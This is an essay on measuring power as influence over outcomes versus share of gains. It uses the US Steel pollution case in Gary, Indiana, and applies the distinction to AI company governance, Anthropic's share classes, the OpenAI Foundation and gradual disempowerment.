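- What would happen if somebody opposed the beneficiary's interests?
- Do others act as they do because they expect the beneficiary to react?
- Would the gain survive a change in what other people want?

The best evidence about opposition comes from occasions when somebody tried it, for example by proposing a tax or going to court. A company that appeals against every decision and always loses has little power, so being able to respond is not enough. It also matters whether the question is about one beneficiary or a whole group. A single investor who leaves a country may make no difference, but all investors leaving together could cause a recession. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, describes a related difficulty. If two people act at once and either could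 have changed somebody's behavior alone, neither made a difference, although each used enough power to produce the result. So if two large employers could each stop a tax by threatening to leave, one has to ask what the council would do if neither could make that threat.

It is harder to find out whether others anticipate a reaction, and Barry's definition of luck can hide this. Company A avoided the tax 90 percent of the time without lobbying. Suppose the council would have spared it only 40 percent of the time if it had known the company could not fight back. Barry's definition counts all 90 percentage points as luck because the company did not try, but only 40 are luck in the ordinary sense. The other 50 come from the council expecting the company to fight back.

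Anticipation leaves little evidence because its main effect is that something does not happen. The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any town, and that outsiders should not pick the ones they consider important. Lukes replies that power can exist even when it is hard to prove. But he accepts that anyone who claims it exists must give grounds for expecting that people would otherwise have acted differently, and must explain how the powerful party prevented them from doing so. Useful evidence includes abandoned drafts, the reasons officials gave, and what happened in similar places where the beneficiary was weaker.

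One test of whether a gain reflects power is whether it would survive a change in other people's preferences. If the British government would have cut its support for farmers once it stopped caring about home-grown food, and farmers could have done nothing about it, their earlier success was luck. But a gain can also survive for reasons unrelated to the beneficiary. If a constitution guarantees a pension that most voters have come to resent, pensioners will keep receiving it even if they cannot defend it. Survival is therefore evidence of power only if the beneficiary's ability to react protects the gain.

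A beneficiary that does not act is lucky if opponents would succeed, nobody is holding back for fear of its reaction, and its gain depends on other people continuing to want the same thing. It has power if it could defeat opposition, or if others give way because they expect it to fight. This power is influence over outcomes rather than a share of the prize (P-power), since there need not be a prize to divide.

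### US Steel and the air in Gary

Lukes's main historical example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of why some American cities took so long to deal with air pollution. Gary and East Chicago, neighboring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies.

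According to Crenson, US Steel hardly took part in Gary's debate over air pollution. Its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up for a long time. One campaigner recalled that company executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, which left the campaigners without an opponent. When the city passed an ordinance, largely because state or federal authorities might otherwise step in, the company influenced its content without acting.

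*Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer, 1974) describes a later conflict over water that provides better evidence about opposition. Federal and state authorities gave US Steel until the end of 1968 to reduce its discharges into the Grand Calumet River. The company obtained two one-year extensions and then asked for more. In 1970 the state ordered it to stop discharging inadequately treated waste. The company appealed, and a court sent the case back, partly because the state board had not taken a transcript of its hearing. A federal prosecution ended in 1972 with a $5,000 fine. US Steel could clearly respond to a challenge, though the authorities' own failures helped it, and it did not always win. At almost the same time, the court that sent back the water case upheld a much stronger order against the company from Gary's own air pollution board.

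Greer also found signs of anticipation. Officials in Gary had a "tacit fear" of a dispute with US Steel, mainly because they thought pressure over water pollution might drive the company away. But he lists several other reasons for their inaction on water pollution. For several years the mayor lacked control of the health board and a majority on the city council, his aides gave water pollution a low priority, and the officials knew little about the state of the river. There was also little public pressure, partly because the city drew its water from three miles out in the lake, and the pollution drifted toward Chicago.

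US Steel kept its freedom to pollute the air through several years of local campaigning, but lost it under the threat of outside intervention. The comparison with East Chicago suggests that a weaker company would have lost it sooner, though the thirteen-year difference may have had other causes. Crenson considered Gary's strong party organization part of the explanation. Yet his data from 51 cities, as Lukes reports them, indicate that strong parties usually held back the pollution issue but helped it where industry had a reputation for power. By that finding, Gary's party should have brought action sooner.

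Barry would conclude that US Steel had power over Gary. A city government that leaves a steelmaker alone for fear of losing jobs is in the same position as one that drops a tax for fear of losing votes, and it does not matter that the steelmaker kept quiet.

Dowding discusses the case and puts more weight on luck. Clean air would have benefited everyone in Gary, so each resident could leave the campaigning to others. This made it hard for them to organize, which was systematic luck for US Steel. Dowding attributes the difference between Gary and East Chicago to chance, such as East Chicago having a public lawyer who could have earned far more elsewhere. Gary's residents may also have thought they would lose jobs if the air were cleaned up. Dowding's remedy is to control pollution throughout the United States, so that no town is at a disadvantage. By his own test, though, US Steel had power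 as well as luck, because it could resist when somebody challenged it.

Lukes concludes that US Steel exercised power by doing nothing. He argues that people would rather not be poisoned, that East Chicago shows what similar people did when they faced a less dominant industry, and that US Steel prevented the same result in Gary through its reputation. The weakest part of his case is his assumption that cleaner air would not have meant higher unemployment. Greer found that the fear of losing the mill had some basis. The cost of pollution controls often influenced decisions to close older steel mills, so some residents might have chosen the smoke even with full information.

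Overall, the evidence supports the view that US Steel had power, although nobody can say how much of the thirteen-year delay it caused. The residents' difficulty in organizing explains why the council faced little pressure, but not why officials were afraid of the company. Companies in the area did sometimes openly threaten to leave. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) reports that in 1969 the acting chief of air pollution control in nearby Hammond complained that a company sometimes only had to call city hall and mention that it could move, and the rules would go unenforced. Such a call makes the company's power easier to prove, but if the officials would have backed down without it, they were still responding to the company's ability to leave.

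## Applying the two meanings to holders of AI systems

Officials in Gary gave way to US Steel because it could close the mill. A company that owns a powerful AI system may be able to withhold something just as valuable, and it may also make a great deal of money. People who worry about AI companies often mention both possibilities together, although the first is about influence over outcomes and the second is about share of the prize.

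An AI-holder is a person, company or state that owns or controls powerful AI systems, or has a claim on their profits. The term covers different positions. An investor with shares in an AI company has a claim on its profits. The directors who decide whether to release a model have control over what it does, even if they own no shares. A government that runs its tax office on another party's model may have neither profits nor control, but it depends on the company that has both.

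These positions can overlap. A government has a claim on AI profits if it taxes them, and some control over AI systems if it can forbid their release.

### Votes and profits at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes five classes of shares that separate votes from profits unusually cleanly.

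| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9 percent of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
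| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

When shareholders decide by simple majority, the founders' single share has a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 1, and everyone with Class A shares is a dummy, as Luxembourg was in 1958. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

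The one exception is that if no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes. Suppose each founder has one vote on how to use the share. With seven founders, a yes-or-no vote can't tie, and each founder is decisive with probability 5/16. If one founder left, the other six would tie in 20 of their 64 possible splits, and the Class A holders would decide. Those holders, as a body, would therefore have an influence of 5/16, the same as each remaining founder.

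The general vote fills only three of the seven seats on the board. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects the other four. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, and each is decisive in that vote with probability 3/8, whether four or all five of the trustees' seats are filled.

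The trust elects four of the seven directors, but its influence over the board's decisions depends on how independently those four vote. If they always voted as the trustees wished, the trust's influence over the board would be 1. If all seven directors made up their own minds, each would have an influence of 5/16 and the trust would have none after the election. The trust's actual influence is probably somewhere in between, because it can also remove the directors it elects.

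A vacant board seat can affect influence as much as the right to fill it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the share sale, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. The board had six directors, and the chief executive was decisive in 20 of the 32 ways the other five could vote, an influence of 0.625. Each of the other directors had an influence of 0.25. Filling the vacant seat would have halved the chief executive's influence.

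The share sale also changed who controlled one board seat. Before the sale, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director. Afterwards, the founders held a majority of the vote for every seat that the trust doesn't fill.

The trust's position is less secure than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. That would give the employees some influence over who governs the company, although the Class E shares that carry this influence pay them nothing.

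### Owners who cannot vote

Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest owners, but their Class N shares carry no votes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. If either company sold its shares to an unconnected buyer, the shares would generally become Class A shares, which carry votes. But those votes would come out of the same 49.9 percent, so the buyer would still be a dummy.

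Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought about $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A. The price of the votes was therefore zero, as the theory predicts for votes that can never change a result. This supports the theory only weakly, because the seven companies agreed to pay the public price and no market set a separate price for Class N.

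Amazon and Google may have influence by other routes. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google over the coming years, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first. Because Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google, which are also its rivals, for both computing and many of its sales, it has reason to avoid conflict with them.

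Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights, such as those that apply when rent goes unpaid, don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Amazon has no influence through votes, but how much it has through contracts is unknown.

### OpenAI's controlling owner

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the body that appoints the board also has one of the largest stakes. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. When the present structure began in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Later share issues may have changed those percentages, but the Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

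Accounts differ on whether anyone other than the nonprofit can remove an OpenAI director. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the Delaware attorney general's statement that only the nonprofit can. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that examined the corporate filings, says in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that two thirds of the shareholders' votes can also remove directors, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in twelve months. The group's account is more detailed and seems more likely to be right.

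On the October 2025 stakes, shareholders would have found it very hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. Removal required two thirds of the shares, and everyone except the Foundation and Microsoft held only 47 percent. Microsoft could therefore block any such removal, but to achieve one it would have needed the support of about 84 percent of those other shares. The shareholders also couldn't choose a replacement, because only the Foundation appoints directors.

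The Foundation's independence is more doubtful than its legal rights. Under the 2025 arrangement, all but one of its directors also sat on the board of the business, and a second director was due to leave the business's board within a year. Both boards have since gained members, including the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). One board's right to dismiss the other adds little to its influence when the same people sit on both. The clearest exception is the Foundation's safety committee, whose chair does not serve on the business's board. The committee can halt the release of a model, so it has influence even if everyone on the business's board wants to go ahead.

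### Governments and the four combinations

Governments can have influence over an AI company without owning any of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before agreeing not to oppose its restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain, and they can enforce those concessions.

Together, these cases give four combinations of influence and gains. Influence here means influence through a vote, an appointment or a legal power, and gains mean a claim on the company's profits.

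| | Gains | No gains |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Anthropic's co-founders; the OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trustees; the two attorneys general |
| No influence | Amazon and Google at Anthropic; the public holders of Class A shares | Someone who uses Claude at work and owns no shares; a foreign government that relies on Claude and can neither tax nor regulate its maker |

A government's place in this table can change when it disagrees with its supplier. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). The department had tried to use its power as a customer, and the company was able to resist. This outcome is better evidence of their relative influence than the size of any contract between them, though it concerns only one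 dispute and the court decided it on legal grounds.

If a government cannot carry out its decisions without one company's AI system, the company is close to being an outsider whose consent those decisions require. But no law requires the company's consent, and its influence lasts only until the government can switch to another supplier.

### Staying rich and losing the say

The table separates gains from influence, and one of the best-known accounts of the dangers of AI depends on the same distinction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

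The argument starts from how people influence these systems now. They sometimes do so deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but more of their influence comes from the systems' dependence on them. Wages make up about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, so businesses mostly produce what people want and rely on paid workers to do it. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Workers will then no longer receive most of the income, and businesses will have less need to respond to them.

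In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people keep a lot of wealth while AI systems control a growing part of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions. People may own shares, receive a basic income from the state or benefit from other redistribution. Growth looks excellent, but almost all of it could eventually go to AI operations that have nothing to do with what people want. In the harsher version, *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford even land, energy and food.

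The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose $100 is spent in an economy, and people direct $70 of it. Later the economy is ten times as large, and they direct $140 of the $1,000 spent. They have twice as much to spend, but they direct only 14 percent of all spending, down from 70 percent.

How much that fall matters depends on how the rest of the money is used. Someone with 14 percent of the votes may have no influence at all, but $140 still buys $140 worth of goods, however much AI systems spend elsewhere. The falling percentage hurts people when they have to bid against AI systems for something scarce, such as land or electricity, or when money affects decisions that bind everybody. Kulveit and colleagues expect both, because they think economic power will shape politics and culture too. The claim that wealth and influence will diverge is therefore more convincing for collective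 decisions than for what people buy for themselves.

The people who own AI companies could be among those who lose influence. An owner who has to leave more and more decisions to AI systems to stay competitive still collects the profits but has less say in what the company does.

### Definitions and an index of AI power

Other writers worry that AI will give a few people too much power over everyone else. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, including when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

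This is a definition of influence, close to Barry's idea of power as the ability to overcome opposition. It concerns actual influence, since it depends on far more than a voting rule. Gains count only as a means to securing outcomes. Stead and Hobbs list the capture of economic value by a few AI developers among the ways people could lose power, but a rich developer who couldn't secure any outcome would not meet their definition.

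The definition also leaves much to judgment. It helps sort scenarios but doesn't produce a number. Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Whether that is enough to disempower a majority depends on what the three companies could make others do and whether they act together.

The AI Power Disparity Index is meant to measure the power one actor has over another, such as a company over the public. It breaks that power into several dimensions, including its bases (resources such as money or data), its means (how the actor uses those resources), its scope (which parts of the other's behavior the actor can affect), and its degree (the probability that the behavior changes). The index also covers what one side gives up to apply pressure and what the other gives up by refusing.

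The designers plan to combine these dimensions into a single measure but have not chosen a formula. They propose using the Delphi method, which surveys experts anonymously over repeated rounds, to choose the indicators and decide how to combine them. The index is still a framework and has produced no scores.

Its separate dimensions look more useful than a single total. Degree is a probability, so it resembles influence, while money is one of the bases. A total that gave equal weight to a holder's influence over its chosen decision and its share of the company would not measure anything people want to know. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would score 50 percent for electing four directors without a stake, and Amazon would score 7.3 percent for owning 14.6 percent without a vote.

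### Why influence seems the right meaning

The people in Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario may live better than anyone does today. That would be a success if we measured only gains. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in that scenario must care about influence, the ability to steer what happens.

Another reason I-power is the relevant notion is that the decisions at stake offer no prize to divide. If a company releases a dangerous model, the model endangers those who opposed the release as well as those who wanted it. A ban on autonomous weapons protects people whether or not they supported it.

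Influence, unlike a share, can also fall for everybody at once. If humans, including the owners of AI companies, gradually lose control of the economy, a measure that only divides a fixed total among humans will not show the change.

Shareholders can also give away most of their stake in a company without losing control of it. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Keeping the pledge would leave each of them with about $4 billion at that price, but it wouldn't reduce their combined 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote.

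Measuring influence from the voting rule alone misses changes in how much the elected government can do and which other parties it has to satisfy. If every job in the country went to an AI system, both would change, but a citizen's a priori chance of being decisive would stay the same because the rule would be the same. One could add an AI company to the rule as a voter whose consent the government needs, and if the company agreed half the time, every citizen's influence would be halved. But this calculation assumes that the government needs the company's consent, which is what one wanted to find out.

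So the argument supports defining power as influence, but not using the a priori Penrose–Banzhaf measure to detect it. The fear is about actual influence, and detecting it requires evidence about what happens when people and holders of AI systems want different things.

### The argument for following the money

Someone might reply that influence is the wrong thing to watch, because everybody can keep an equal vote while the profits go to a few. A constitution can survive unchanged in a country whose citizens no longer own or earn much. On this view, a shift in power shows up first in who gets the money.

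Gains can also buy influence later. In the lobbying game for the seven-member council, a lobby that wanted a bill needed $200,000 to get it past an opponent with $100,000 to spend. An AI-holder with $150,000 would fail, because the opponent could afford to buy a group of members large enough to block the bill. With $200,000, it would be certain to succeed. If real politics works anything like this, influence may stay low for years while wealth builds up, and then rise suddenly. A measure of influence taken before the rise would not predict it.

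Governments' sources of income may matter even more than lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits, and no longer by taxes on its citizens' work, will have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. AI companies wouldn't need to pay politicians to gain influence, because a finance minister would know that the state depended on their taxes, just as ministers already know that investors might leave.

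Share of the prize is also easier to measure than influence through anticipation, which leaves little trace. Companies have to publish their large shareholdings, and anyone can multiply the number of shares by the price.

These are good reasons to track gains, but they depend mainly on gains being a cause or an early sign of influence over outcomes. If holding $161 billion in shares never enabled Amazon to change any decision, most people who fear concentrated power would have little to fear from it. Some would still reasonably object to the inequality, but that objection doesn't require calling the inequality power.

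Wealth also does not turn into influence at a fixed rate. In the lobbying game, the opponent's budget mattered as much as the AI-holder's, and doubling both would have left the result unchanged. A report on gains should therefore also include how much the other side has.

### Where both definitions fail

A holder of AI systems that has no vote scores zero on both measures, however rich it is and however many officials fear it. Zero is the correct score for Amazon's power in Anthropic's shareholder vote, but it is useless as a measure of Amazon's power in the world.

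P-power also does not fit AI profits, because it assumes a fixed prize that goes only to the winning side. Investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $965 billion in May 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November. Its profits do not go only to the winning side either, since every Class A share has the same claim on them whichever way its owner votes, and every Class N share has that claim without voting.

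Applying the Shapley–Shubik index anyway would wrongly assign the whole prize to the founders' share, which has no claim on profits. That share wins every general vote by itself, so its index is 1. The private benefits of control, such as generous salaries or contracts with friends, might be a real prize, and P-power could apply to those. But they are separate from the profits and presumably much smaller.

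One could repair both definitions by replacing a priori influence with actual influence and the prize with any expected gain. The revised definitions would be sensible, but neither of the two standard indices would measure them. The distinction between changing an outcome and gaining from it still applies.

Influence therefore seems the better meaning of power for AI-holders, with gains reported alongside it and labelled as gains. P-power in the strict sense is still useful where people vote on how to split a sum of AI money, as happens under some ways of sharing AI wealth.

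### Sharing the wealth

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, the shares were worth about $70 billion. Divided equally among some 340 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of a little over $200 each. The fund could become much larger if the company does.

The fund's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, so its beneficiaries will gain from Anthropic's success, but the shares won't give them any say in what Anthropic builds. The fund is a modest transfer of power to the public if power means a share of the gains, but if power means influence, the fund transfers no power over AI, though it may do a lot of good.

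Giving the fund ordinary voting shares wouldn't give the public influence. Even if a government bought every Class A share for its citizens, it would have 49.9 percent of the general vote and would lose to the founders' single share whenever it disagreed with them. To have influence, the public would need something like the trust's right to elect directors or the right of OpenAI's safety committee to stop a release, neither of which requires owning shares with a claim on profits.

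The OpenAI Foundation looks like the better model because it has both a large stake and the right to appoint directors, but it has so far handed over little of the wealth it holds for the public. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year came to about $41 million, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation had held its stake in this form for only two months and has promised $25 billion for health and for protection against the risks of AI. But people get neither gains nor influence from the money until it reaches them.

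Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every adult $20,000 a year. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, already includes redistribution much like this, so the payments can't cure it by themselves. They could even make it worse, because a government that needs the tax revenue may hesitate to restrict the companies that provide it, and citizens whose payments rise with AI profits also have a reason to oppose restrictions.

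On the other hand, people with a secure income can afford to strike, campaign or turn down work they object to. Ordinary citizens, like billionaires, can turn gains into influence, but it is harder for them because millions of people would have to organize first. Whether the payments strengthen or weaken citizens probably depends on who can cut the payments off. A payment that the constitution guarantees leaves people freer to oppose an AI company than one that a minister can cancel.

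Somebody also has to decide how to divide a public fund. If five regional representatives split $70 billion by majority vote and can leave the losers out, each has P-power worth $14 billion to their region. A council could therefore have a lot of P-power over AI wealth even though its members have no influence over what an AI system does or any other decision about AI.

### When gains have become control

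A claim that the holder of an AI system has turned its gains into control needs evidence that those gains changed someone's decision. The kind of evidence depends on where the holder is said to have control.

Inside a company, control is easiest to detect when investors and directors want different things. Suppose Anthropic's board planned to delay a model for safety reasons, a supplier threatened to hold back financing, and the board released the model on time. Minutes or letters linking the threat to the release would be strong evidence of control. Constant agreement between a board and its suppliers is much weaker evidence, because both may simply want the company to grow. Changes to the rules also matter, such as a new agreement that gives a non-voting investor a board seat or a right to approve certain decisions.

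In politics, comparisons like the one between Gary and East Chicago can help tell influence from luck. If a state that is home to a large AI company rejects rules that similar states adopt, and officials say they fear losing the company, the company's wealth is probably giving it influence. If officials say instead that voters like the company's products, the company may only be lucky.

A supplier's power over a government that uses its AI systems depends mainly on how long the government could manage without the supplier. A department that can switch to another model within a week has little to fear from a refusal. If switching would take three years, officials may give way before the company has asked for anything. It also helps to look at actual refusals and whether the government backed down, found a replacement or forced the company to comply.

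A rising share price would not be enough to show that an AI company influences outcomes, because it shows only the company's gains. Even a record of meetings with ministers would not show what the ministers would have done without them.

### Reporting the two side by side

Anyone who reports on an AI-holder's power should name the decision first, because a holder may have complete influence over one and none over another. The influence then needs a label that says whether it comes from the voting rule alone or from evidence about behavior. The gains need a date and a price. For Anthropic at its public offering, such a report could begin like this:

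| Holder | Decision | Influence under the rule | Value of stake at $83 a share | Other possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' company | General shareholder vote | 1 | None; each founder separately owns about $20 billion | Two founders sit on the board |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of four directors | 1 | None | Can remove those directors |
| Amazon | General shareholder vote | 0 | $161 billion | Computing contracts; sales of Claude |
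| Google | General shareholder vote | 0 | $147 billion | Computing contracts; sales of Claude |
| Public Benefit Fund | General shareholder vote | 0 | $70 billion | Unknown |

The zeros in the influence column are certain because they follow from the voting rule. The last column has no numbers because there is not enough evidence for any, and a guess beside the zeros would look equally reliable.

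A second report a year later would be more informative than the first. If Amazon's stake doubled in value, the entry for its gains would change, but its influence under the rule would stay at zero. If evidence emerged that its computing contracts had determined when Anthropic released a model, the report would need a new row for that decision, with an estimate of how often Amazon got its way against the directors' wishes.
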